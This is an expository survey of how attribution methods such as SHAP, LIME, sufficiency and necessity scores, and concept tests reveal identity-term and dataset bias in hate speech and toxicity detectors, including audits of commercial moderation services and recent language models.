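In real models, too, the word or fact whose removal changes a decision is not necessarily the one that preserves it when the others are removed. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent language models to choose a financial advisor for a client and to rate how risky a prompt was. Each model also named the three factors that had influenced it most. The researchers changed each factor to measure its necessity, and kept it while removing the others to measure its sufficiency. Depending on the model, the rank correlation between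 necessity and sufficiency ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 for the advisors and from 0.38 to 0.87 for the prompts. Rankings of only three factors are coarse, but a single ranking could not have represented both measures.

### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, propose giving each word two scores. Unlike Joshi and colleagues, who ask what would happen to the correct label, they ask what would happen to the detector's prediction. For a word in a text that the detector has flagged, the scores are

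necessity = P(*f*(*c* with the word replaced) = harmless | *c* contains the word, *f*(*c*) = hateful)

sufficiency = P(*f*(*c* with the word put in) = hateful | *c* lacks the word, *f*(*c*) = harmless)

where *f* is the detector and *c* is a text similar to the one being explained. They estimate the scores as follows:

1. They blank out random sets of words. For necessity the set includes the word in question, and for sufficiency it leaves the word in place.
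2. A language model fills each gap with between one and seven tokens.
3. The detector classifies the resulting texts, about 100 per word for each score.
4. For necessity, they average the change in the prediction. A text with *k* replaced words has a weight proportional to 1/*k*, so lightly edited texts count most.
5. For sufficiency, they measure how far the average prediction is from a baseline. If the original text has *n* words, the weight is 1/(*n* − *k*), so a text that keeps only the word in question counts most.

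The language model is GPT-2, which Balkır and colleagues trained further on 130,430 harmless texts. They excluded hateful texts because the model might otherwise have written new insults around the word "women". A good detector would flag those insults, and the test would wrongly attribute the flag to "women". Using a language model also avoids the fragments that deletion leaves, and a user can read the new texts to judge whether the test was fair. The quality of the new texts was mixed and got worse with more gaps.

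The estimates only approximate the definitions, because most of the texts used to estimate necessity also have other words replaced, and the method divides the change in the prediction equally among all the replaced words.

### Six detectors and two groups

Balkír and colleagues fine-tuned six BERT classifiers on two datasets of tweets (Founta and Davidson) and one of Reddit posts (Vidgen). For each dataset, they trained one classifier to detect hate speech and another to detect abuse in general, which need not target a protected group.

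They computed the scores on explicitly hateful HateCheck sentences about women and Muslims, 60 for each group, leaving out any that the classifier had missed. Then they compared the scores with the classifiers' errors on different sentences, including 45 neutral or positive ones about each group, such as "I love women". In the table, "false alarms" is the share of these harmless sentences that the classifier flagged.

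| Classifier | "Muslims": SHAP | Sufficiency | False alarms | "women": SHAP | Sufficiency | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.84 | 0.81 | 78% | 0.36 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, abuse | **0.39** | **0.82** | **78%** | −0.07 | 0.34 | 2% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | 0.74 | 78% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 2% |
| Davidson, abuse | **0.37** | **0.41** | **22%** | 0.42 | 0.43 | 31% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.95 | 0.88 | 82% | 0.89 | 0.71 | 36% |
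| Vidgen, abuse | 0.75 | 0.88 | 96% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 42% |

The Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, whose figures are in bold, are real counterparts to the two invented detectors. They give "Muslims" nearly the same average SHAP value, but one flags 35 of the 45 harmless sentences and the other flags 10. Sufficiency is twice as high for the classifier with more false alarms. The Davidson classifier's SHAP value reflects necessity more (0.83, compared with 0.65 for the Founta classifier).

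In one example, the Founta hate classifier was given the sentence "These Muslims disgust me so much". "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1, while "disgust" had a necessity of only 0.20. When "women" replaced "Muslims", "women" had a sufficiency of 0.30 and "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96. The classifier's prediction depended heavily on the verb when the sentence was about women, but only slightly when it was about Muslims.

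SHAP tracked false alarms better than the comparison in bold suggests. Within each of the six classifiers, the group with the higher SHAP value also had more false alarms. For "women", the three classifiers with the highest SHAP values were the three with many false alarms. Across all twelve classifier-group pairs, the published averages correlate with false alarms at 0.76 for SHAP and 0.95 for sufficiency.

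LIME did worse, with a correlation of 0.62. It gave "Muslims" an average value of −0.002 in the Davidson hate classifier, so a reader would conclude that the word hardly mattered, yet the classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims. LIME also gave "women" almost the same value in the Founta abuse and Vidgen hate classifiers (0.011 and 0.012), although their false alarm rates were 2% and 36%. It put the two groups in the right order in five of the six classifiers, but the differences were all under 0.05.

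The success of sufficiency is not very surprising, because the method comes close to measuring false alarms directly. It puts "Muslims" into mostly harmless text and measures how often the classifier flags the result. A developer who only wants to know about "Muslims" could write harmless sentences containing the word and count how many are flagged. The score is more useful for finding suspicious words that nobody thought to test. It doesn't reliably estimate the false-alarm rate, since "women" and "Muslims" had similar sufficiency scores (0.71 and 0.74) but very different false-alarm rates (36% and 78%). The results come from one training run per classifier and from short, simple sentences.

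Necessity is meant to identify a different problem, which is that a detector may react to abuse regardless of who or what is targeted. Group names should be less necessary to a classifier trained on abuse than to one trained on hate speech, and they were in five of the six comparisons, all except "women" in the Davidson classifiers. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores for both groups, 0.54 and 0.65, and flagged 37% of complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier, which scored 0.96 and 0.97, flagged none.

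The Founta abuse classifier also flagged 72% of abuse directed at individuals, as in "You make me sick". HateCheck counts these flags as errors because the sentences have no protected target, but they are correct for an abuse detector. The same low necessity score can therefore be a fault in a hate speech detector and appropriate in an abuse detector, so an auditor has to know what the label was supposed to mean before judging the score.

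Balkır and colleagues repeated the calculation with BERT's mask token in place of the generated text. Sufficiency barely changed, but the necessity of "women" in the Founta abuse classifier fell from 0.54 to 0.19. The pattern across classifiers remained similar. Masking is much faster, but the necessity scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Comparing texts and comparing detectors

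In the BERT experiment, SHAP ordered the two groups correctly within each classifier but could not separate two different classifiers. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in a larger experiment, reported in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They tested 16 variants of attribution methods, including Kernel SHAP, on BERT, RoBERTa and three larger language models. For each text, they replaced the group's name with the names of other groups and recorded how much the probability changed. They then checked whether the change was larger in texts where the group's name had a large attribution.

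Within one model, the best methods identified such texts well. These included occlusion, which removes one token at a time, and several gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Wang and colleagues did not name Kernel SHAP among the best.

Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. Swapping the names in a separate set of texts and measuring the change predicted the fairest model more reliably, and often took less computation. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes how its attributions behave, so the same value can mean different things in two models. A developer can therefore use attributions to find texts worth checking, but should compare detectors by their behaviour.

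Attributions predicted gaps in false positive rates between groups no better than chance. This is limited evidence against attributions, because the gaps measured directly on the first set of texts did not predict those on the second set either. That suggests the gaps were too unstable for any method to predict.

### Testing a concept instead of a word

Some cues are broader than any single word. A detector may treat any strongly negative description of a group as abuse, whether the word is "disgusting", "vile" or "appalling", and a ranking would spread the cue's importance across dozens of words. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) use the term "false global sufficiency" for this fault, in which a concept is relevant to abuse but the detector has learned to treat it as always enough to label a text abusive.

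The study compared three RoBERTa classifiers of toxic or offensive language, named after their training data: Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval. The baseline test used 140 hateful HateCheck sentences, such as "Women are disgusting", and 140 harmless ones, such as "You have to stop calling women disgusting". Averaged over all thresholds, the error rate was 0.41 for Civil Comments, 0.40 for Jigsaw and 0.50 for TweetEval. Flagging every sentence would also give 0.50, because half of the sentences are harmless, so TweetEval hardly separated the two kinds.

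Their alternative requires no labelled test sentences. It builds on TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method from image recognition, and works as follows:

1. Fill the template "[group] are [emotion word]" with protected groups and several hundred words for disgust and anger.
2. Record the classifier's internal representation of each sentence, which is a list of numbers, and do the same for random tweets.
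3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction that leads from the random tweets to the concept sentences is a vector *v*.
4. Take 2,000 other tweets and calculate how the score for "abusive" would change if each tweet's representation moved slightly in that direction.

For a tweet *x*, the change is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*e*(*x*)) · *v*

where *e*(*x*) is the representation, *h* turns it into a score, and ∇*h* is the gradient of *h*. The direction score is the share of tweets for which *S*(*x*) is positive. Nejadgholi and colleagues add a magnitude score, which sums the positive values and divides by the number of tweets. A concept that nearly always raises the score but only slightly will have a high direction score and a low magnitude score. They repeat the calculation with different samples and compare the scores with those for random concepts.

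The usual direction score was 1 for both the Jigsaw and TweetEval classifiers, so it did not distinguish between them. Their magnitude scores were 0.04 and 0.15, and only TweetEval's differed significantly from that of random concepts. Both classifiers had learned to associate negative descriptions with abuse, but the concept influenced TweetEval much more, and TweetEval also performed worst on the HateCheck sentences.

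The concept scores identified the worst classifier but could not reliably rank the other two. In a second experiment, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested disgust, anger, sadness and fear separately, using sentences about unprotected groups such as teachers. For all four emotions, Civil Comments made more errors than Jigsaw but had a lower magnitude score. For anger, its average error rate was almost the same as TweetEval's (0.35 compared with 0.36), but its magnitude score was much lower (0.02 compared with 0.17).

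Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare classifiers, because the absolute values have no clear meaning. They also warn that a classifier may have flaws the method does not detect. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used to audit a commercial service.

### When a group's name matters too little

Some detectors still flag harmless mentions of a group. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier evaluation of hate speech detectors on machine-written texts. Among texts about gay people, Perspective flagged 87 correctly and 508 wrongly. One text that the detectors misclassified begins "Gay people are awesome".

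Current language models do far better on HateCheck than the detectors of 2020. In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four current models to classify HateCheck's sentences. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and on harmless ones, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, still flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, but no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. However, HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs only for some groups, and eight of the 13 harmless sentences about Black people that the model flagged contained them.

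Wang and Song therefore also compared results on 421 HateCheck sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups in turn. When only the group changed, most of the differences in false alarms disappeared. However, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. These explanations may not be the actual reasons its verdicts differed.

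In these sentences, "women" has too little influence. An attribution would probably give the word a low value, which would reassure an auditor looking only for over-reliance on group names. All four models also tended to flag abuse with no protected target, such as "You are human garbage". Such sentences made up 24 of the 26 that all four models got wrong.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women did not shrink significantly in either model. It also lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed more of the hateful statements about immigrants. Its gap for that group grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations cited this omission. HateCheck labels those statements as hateful, so answers that followed its definition literally were counted as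 errors.

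## Identity terms in the explanations of hate speech and toxicity detectors

An early toxicity model at Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the error to the training data, which consisted of 127,820 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled the comments as toxic or not.

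The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the share of comments with the word that were toxic:

P(toxic | word) = P(toxic) × P(word | toxic) / P(word)

In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same rate, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. The last column of this table shows the results of the same calculation for other words. These values are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

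| Word | In toxic comments | In all comments | Implied share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

Only about 640 of these comments contained the word "gay", and some 270 of those were harmless, so a model that labelled every comment containing the word as toxic would be right more often than wrong. Dixon and colleagues argue that their neural network was capable of using context but was trained on too few harmless examples to learn to do so.

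To correct this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most skewed terms, enough to bring each term's toxic share down to the average. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. For a control model, they added 4,620 random passages instead.

To measure the effect, they put 51 identity terms into templates such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ...", which produced 77,000 test sentences. They then added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate:

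Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

This sum fell by 29% with the targeted passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The false positive rates were still uneven, but the comparison with the control is good evidence that the skewed data caused much of the problem.

Dixon and colleagues call this fault unintended bias and distinguish it from unfairness, which depends on how a website uses the score. A site that deletes high-scoring comments makes it harder to discuss gay people. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish the ones they approve, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

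Because templates are short and artificial, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large set of real comments labelled for the groups they mention, now called Civil Comments. *UNMASK* (2026) found that BERT and RoBERTa use religious keywords and sexual orientation terms, among other cues, on this dataset.

### Identity words in Kennedy and colleagues' rankings

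Kennedy and colleagues looked for the same fault in the models themselves. They trained a logistic regression on 24,353 Gab posts, of which 2,027 were hateful. They found 25 words that name a group among those with the largest weights, including "homosexual", "muslim" and "black".

For their fine-tuned BERT, they estimated word importance with a method called Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which is not a form of SHAP. To score a word, SOC has a language model write alternatives for the neighbouring words. In each version it then blanks out the word and records how far the detector's score falls. The importance is the average fall:

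φ(*w*) = E[ *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *w*) ]

Here *s*(*x*) is the detector's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", and E is the average over the alternative neighbourhoods. SHAP masks the other words in many combinations, while SOC replaces only the nearby words with plausible text. Because the neighbours vary, SOC mostly measures a word's effect independently of the phrase it is in.

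Kennedy and colleagues averaged these values over the test posts. Several slurs were in the top 20, but so were "mosques" (4th), "jews" (6th), "islam" (11th), "homosexuality" (12th) and "muslim" (20th). The list also contained "niro", "nitrous" and "nihon", a Japanese name for Japan. These three words start with the same two letters as the top-ranked slur, so they probably made the list because BERT's tokenizer gives them a piece in common with it.

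To test whether this reliance caused errors, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles, each containing at least one of the 25 words. They assumed that none of the articles contained hate speech, except in quotations. BERT classified 77.8% of them correctly and flagged the rest as hate speech.

Deleting the 25 words from all training and test texts raised this accuracy to 89.8%, but F1 on the Gab posts fell from 67.9 to 63.4. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the detector flags), and the loss was mostly in recall. Without these words, a detector cannot distinguish an insult aimed at a religious group from the same insult aimed at a football team.

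### A penalty on the explanation

Kennedy and colleagues' alternative leaves the words in place and penalises the detector during training for giving them importance. Training normally minimises a measure of classification error, *L*′. They minimise

*L* = *L*′ + α Σ φ(*w*)²

where the sum runs over the group names in a text and α sets the strength of the penalty. A name with an importance of 2 adds 0.4 to the total if α is 0.1, and 4 if α is 1. Reducing its importance to 0.5 cuts these amounts to 0.025 and 0.25. Because of the square, the detector also pays for treating a name as a sign of harmlessness.

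The table shows averages over ten training runs, in percent except for F1.

| BERT version | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Names deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

With the strong penalty, the detector did as well on newspaper articles as it did with the names deleted, and it found more of the hateful Gab posts. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this is because SOC averages out the effect of particular phrases, so the penalty discourages the detector from reacting to "Muslim" alone but allows it to react to "Muslim" next to an insult. Their explanation is supported by the results of a simpler penalty, which blanks out the name without varying its neighbours. It reached 89.4% on the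 newspaper articles, but its F1 was only 64.1, close to that for deletion.

Although the strong penalty reduced false alarms on newspapers, it lowered precision on posts from Gab, the social network the detector was trained for, from 69.9% to 64.3%. Judging by the averages, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 143 of the 1,214 harmless Gab posts, compared with 107 for the unchanged version. The weak penalty avoided this loss of precision, but it reduced false alarms on newspapers by less than half as much. Its small gain in F1 could be due to chance, since the unchanged detector's F1 had a standard deviation of 3.1 between runs.

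The size of the problem also depended on the training data. When Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, it was already 92.3% accurate on articles containing the ten relevant group names. The strong penalty raised this to 95.4% and barely changed F1.

After training with the penalty, "jews" dropped 773 places in the Gab ranking and "muslim" dropped 1,855. These drops alone are weak evidence about the detector's behaviour, because the training rewarded low importance for these words. The newspaper test is better evidence. "Poisoned", "infection" and "rotting" moved into the top 20, which Kennedy and colleagues take as a sign that the detector had learned more about dehumanising language. But "stayed", "ought" and "alive" also moved up, which is much harder to explain.

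### Later attempts to reduce the bias

Wang and colleagues compared several remedies on Civil Comments, including Dixon and colleagues' idea of balancing toxic and harmless examples. Balancing reduced the average change in BERT's predicted probability after a name swap from 1.27 to 0.71 percentage points for religion but increased it from 3.17 to 4.43 points for race.

Training BERT on extra copies of the texts with the group names swapped worked better by this measure. For race, the average change fell to 0.50 points. But the gap between the false negative rates for texts about Black people and texts about white people grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points. People write different things about different groups, so a detector whose output hardly changes when the names are swapped can still make more errors on texts about one group.

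Wang and colleagues also found that using explanations as a training signal helped reduce bias, which supports Kennedy and colleagues' general approach. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) takes the opposite approach and trains the detector to focus on words that people had marked as decisive. It does this through BERT's attention, the internal numbers that control how much each word draws on the others. In one example, an ordinary BERT gave the most attention to "you", while the retrained model focused on "hate" and "all".

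The retrained model's highlights matched people's choices with a precision of 0.935, higher than for LIME or SHAP, as expected for a model trained to match those choices. This result is evidence that the explanation looks right to people, but only weak evidence that the model uses the highlighted words as people do.

### Five commercial services

By 2024, the companies that sell moderation services had known about this problem for years. Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the companies had fixed it by sending about five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective.

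They used four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Two were ToxiGen and HateXplain, mentioned earlier. The others were Civil Comments and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which contains many posts that express stereotypes without open insults. Each table cell gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate, in percent.

| Service | ToxiGen | HateXplain | Civil Comments | SBIC |
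|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7 / 52 | 44 / 20 | 8 / 8 | 13 / 25 |
| Google | 39 / 36 | 77 / 4 | 58 / 2 | 50 / 22 |
| Microsoft | 16 / 64 | 61 / 10 | 20 / 28 | 32 / 42 |
| OpenAI | 6 / 33 | 41 / 9 | 17 / 26 | 9 / 53 |
| Perspective | 1 / 75 | 42 / 21 | 3 / 21 | 22 / 55 |

All five services flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, and most of them missed many hateful texts in ToxiGen and SBIC. A service's results on one dataset were a poor guide to its results on another. Perspective's AUC, the probability that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one, was 97% on Civil Comments, which was published by Perspective's own developer, Jigsaw. On the other three datasets it was between 70% and 83%.

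### The term-swap test

Error rates can differ between groups because the texts about one group are harder to classify. To remove this difference, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the group's name and compared the scores. Their measure comes from Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Garg and colleagues' example is a toxicity classifier that labels "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. For each pair of texts, the audit calculates

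difference = score with the majority term − score with the minority term

so a negative result means that the minority term scored higher. There were 34 pairs of terms, including "muslim" and "christian", "gay" and "straight", and "woman" and "man". Inserting them into Dixon and colleagues' templates gave 25,738 pairs of sentences, and posts from HateXplain gave another 9,190.

The clearest result was that LGBTQIA+ terms scored higher than their counterparts in every sample and for every service. The average difference for "gay" was −0.24, compared with −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service had the largest differences for Muslim and Jewish terms, but these disappeared in hateful texts. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

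Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than their counterparts, as did terms for Asian people in some samples. The comparison term was "white", which also raises scores, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the services favour these groups. In the "Being ... is fun" example, "White" averaged 0.33, "Latinx" 0.24 and "Asian" 0.21. The test shows which of two terms has the larger effect, so two terms with equally large effects would look unbiased.

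On ToxiGen, Google's service was no better than guessing at separating hateful from harmless texts about Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues therefore expected a large difference between "muslim" and "christian", but didn't find one. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors, but "islam" was among the terms they swapped in the HateXplain posts.

Another possible explanation is that the service reacts to religion in general. Besides categories such as "Toxic" and "Insult", Google's service returns scores for topics, including "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Firearms & weapons". The auditors used the highest score among the categories that best fitted each dataset, and their appendix lists these topics in the configuration for Google. If that calculation included the topic scores, a neutral sentence about Judaism could have counted as hateful only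 because it was about religion. Replacing "muslim" with "christian" would then make little difference. The audit doesn't confirm this, and it reports that Google's false positive rate stayed high in several configurations.

### SHAP on the misclassified texts

The SHAP explanations cover only the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. The auditors grouped tokens with similar meanings, such as "woman", "women" and "female", and averaged the SHAP values within each group. These were the top five for false positives:

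| Service | ToxiGen | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | dumb, asshole, homosexuality, caucasian, rites | coward, uts, porn, penis, rats |
| Google | weapon, mormon, drunk, hindu, bullying | tax, christians, gay, slut, raped |
| Microsoft | dumb, crap, child, breast, holy | bitch, gay, loser, violence, arabic |
| OpenAI | gay, kill, chinese, muslim, christians | ded, traitor, two forms of a racial slur, jews |
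| Perspective | terrorist, a racial slur, queer, black, are | gay, fucked, loser, coward, balls |

About 16 of the 50 entries are ordinary words for a social group or refer directly to one, as "homosexuality" does. Every service has at least one such entry. The share is higher among the first 50 tokens of Google's list for ToxiGen, where 26 are identity terms. Google's lists also fit the topic-based explanation, since "tax", "weapon", "mormon" and "hindu" each match one of Google's topic categories.

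The rankings may exaggerate the role of identity terms because they cover only errors. A text counts as a false positive only if its score is above the threshold. If the fully masked text scores lower than the original, the SHAP values must add up to a positive number, so at least one word must have a positive value. In a neutral sentence about Hindus, "Hindu" is an obvious candidate.

The lists are also based on very different numbers of texts. ToxiGen has about 3,900 harmless texts, so Google's false positive rate amounts to about 1,500 texts and Perspective's to fewer than 50. With so few texts, chance can easily put a word like "are" in the top five. The placeholder adds more uncertainty, because the auditors replaced words with BERT's mask token, which a service built on a different model may process as an unfamiliar word.

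In the hateful texts that the services missed, the tokens that lowered the score most included "lucky", "health" and "brave". Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services depend on identity terms, and so miss hate that is implied or refers to a group indirectly. That may be part of the reason, but implied hate also tends to lack insults and threats. Using SHAP on the missed texts alone can't determine how much each explanation contributes.

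### Coding the errors by hand

Two of the auditors hand-coded a random 5% sample of the errors, which contained 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. The table gives the main categories of false positives, as percentages of each service's texts.

| Why the text was harmless | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
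| Description of a hateful topic without endorsing it | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Slur used in a harmless way | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Counter-speech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Coder thought it was hateful after all | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13 |

Neutral mentions were the largest category for Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, but they never made up more than 27% of the errors. For Google, neutral mentions and descriptions of hateful topics together made up about half. Perspective had few errors on neutral mentions and more on slurs.

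Implied hate was the largest or second-largest category of false negatives for every service, at 19% to 28%. Between 8% and 15% of the missed texts referred to a group by an unusual name or a paraphrase. The coders thought another 7% to 12% were not hateful.

When both auditors coded the same texts independently, their agreement was 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures exclude texts that either auditor was unsure about, and only one person coded most of the sample, so differences of a few percentage points between services mean little. The SHAP highlights also guided the coding, so it is not an independent check on SHAP.

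### The services since the audit

The queries date from March to August 2024, and at least two of the services have changed or are about to. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw is not offering direct help migrating to a replacement.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews what users knew about the service. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Any ranking of Perspective's most influential words therefore describes the version that was running when the ranking was made.

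The 2026 review comes with Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so that researchers can still study the service after it closes. They will be able to compare error rates between groups, but not to compute new SHAP explanations, which need scores for masked versions of each text, or to run new swap tests on texts whose altered versions aren't in the collection.

The audit tested OpenAI's text-moderation-001. The endpoint now offers omni-moderation-latest, and OpenAI can change the model behind that name. Google's service was running a PaLM 2 model dated August 2023, while Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose their versions. The audit's figures apply to the services as they were in 2024, so a buyer today would have to repeat the tests.

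### Evidence from other texts and newer models

ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups, so errors involving group names are bound to be common there. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested detectors, including Perspective, on real tweets in several languages. The main source of false alarms was profane or aggressive language that wasn't aimed at a protected group. Such tweets made up, on average, 38% of those with the highest hate scores (the top 0.5%). A detector could therefore still flag far too much even if every error on neutral mentions of groups were fixed.

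*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar pattern in SHAP explanations of a toxicity model. For some false positives, SHAP attributed the prediction to a single swear word or piece of political jargon that was harmless in context. The audit's lists contain words like these, such as "dumb", "loser" and "coward".

A detector can react to group names even when its top-ranked words are swear words. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models*, examined a hate speech detector built by another team at their company, the consultancy PwC. They ranked its words by SHAP over the hateful comments and found profanity at the top. But when they filled templates with the names of religious groups, harmless sentences about Muslims scored 15.6% on average, compared with 11.2% for the same sentences about Christians.

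The training data help explain why the ranking missed this. "Muslim" appeared in 0.0175% of 34,220 tweets, or about six, and "islam" in one. These words were probably just as rare in the explained comments. The detector is also unlikely to have learned much from six tweets. A more likely source is the word representations it used, which others had trained on a large collection of web pages. Singh and colleagues found that religious terms had more uneven associations than gender terms in these representations.

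The difference barely showed in their summary measure either. Hateful sentences about Muslims also scored 4.4 points higher than those about Christians. The measure counts a higher score as an advantage for the group when the sentence is hateful and as a disadvantage when it is harmless, so the two gaps nearly cancelled out.

A large attribution to one group's name can also be a sign that a detector misses hate against other groups. Mosca, Wich and Groh (2021), in *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a small neural network to detect racist and sexist tweets. They wrote one tweet calling Muslims "the worst, together with their god" and another calling Black people "the worst, together with their slang". The network gave the first a 75% probability of being racist and the second 24%. The word "muslims" had a large Shapley value in the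 first tweet, while no word in the second had much effect.

Together, the two explanations suggest that the network had learned about hostility to Muslims in particular. On its own, the first explanation makes the value for "muslims" look like a strength, because the tweet is racist. The evidence is limited to one pair of tweets, which differ in more than the group's name.

Swapping the group named in a text has a smaller effect on current language models, but it still changes some verdicts. Wang and Song measured the share of HateCheck's hateful templates that got different verdicts depending on the group named. It was 10.5% for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

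They also compared the models' reasons. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it described the statement as personal or denied that it was aimed at a group. But for at least one other group in the same template, it gave the target's protected status as a reason for calling the statement hateful.

Reclaimed slurs are difficult for newer systems as well. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four models built for moderation on three slurs, using posts that members of the targeted communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. Whether a model was built for moderation made little difference to how it handled reclaimed uses. Chance and Chang argue that these cases need judgement about context, which a definition in the prompt can't supply.

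## Topic, source and dataset words in the explanations of detectors

Detectors also learn to associate harmless words other than group names with abuse. In a collection of tweets widely used to train abuse detectors, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most closely tied to the abuse label. Such associations come from how people collect and label the training texts.

### Keyword searches and prolific authors

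Abuse is rare on social media, with one estimate for Twitter putting it between 0.1% and 3% of tweets. A random sample contains few examples, so researchers often search for words they expect to find near abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined the effects on six datasets. The football words come from the dataset they call Waseem, whose creators used 17 search terms. The searches brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and a lot of those tweets were sexist.

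Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for a word *w* is

PMI(*w*, abuse) = ln [ P(abuse | *w*) / P(abuse) ]

In this dataset, 35.3% of the tweets are abusive. A word that occurs only in abusive tweets therefore gets the highest possible value, ln(1/0.353) or 1.04, and a word unrelated to abuse gets 0. The top ten words also included "comedian", "mankind" and "driver". In another Twitter dataset, sampled almost at random, the top ten were all swear words, slurs and insults.

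PMI describes the data, not a detector, so Wiegand and colleagues also trained a classifier on the Waseem tweets and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 350 of them (70%), but at most 25 (5%) were abusive, so at least 325 of the flags were false alarms. The same words had helped the classifier on the original dataset, where F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7 when Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words.

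Removing the search terms instead lowered F1 to 76.3. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones, so a search term can be associated with either class. *ID-XCB* (2024) reports that the creators of two cyberbullying datasets, from Instagram and Vine, searched for conversations containing toxic words, and warns that detectors can give swear words too much importance. The harmless conversations found this way should also contain swear words, which would weaken the link between swearing and bullying, but only if the annotators didn't treat swearing itself as bullying.

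A few authors can also dominate a dataset. In the Waseem dataset, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A detector can score well on this dataset by recognising three people's favourite topics and phrases, much as the newsgroup classifier recognised names in message headers.

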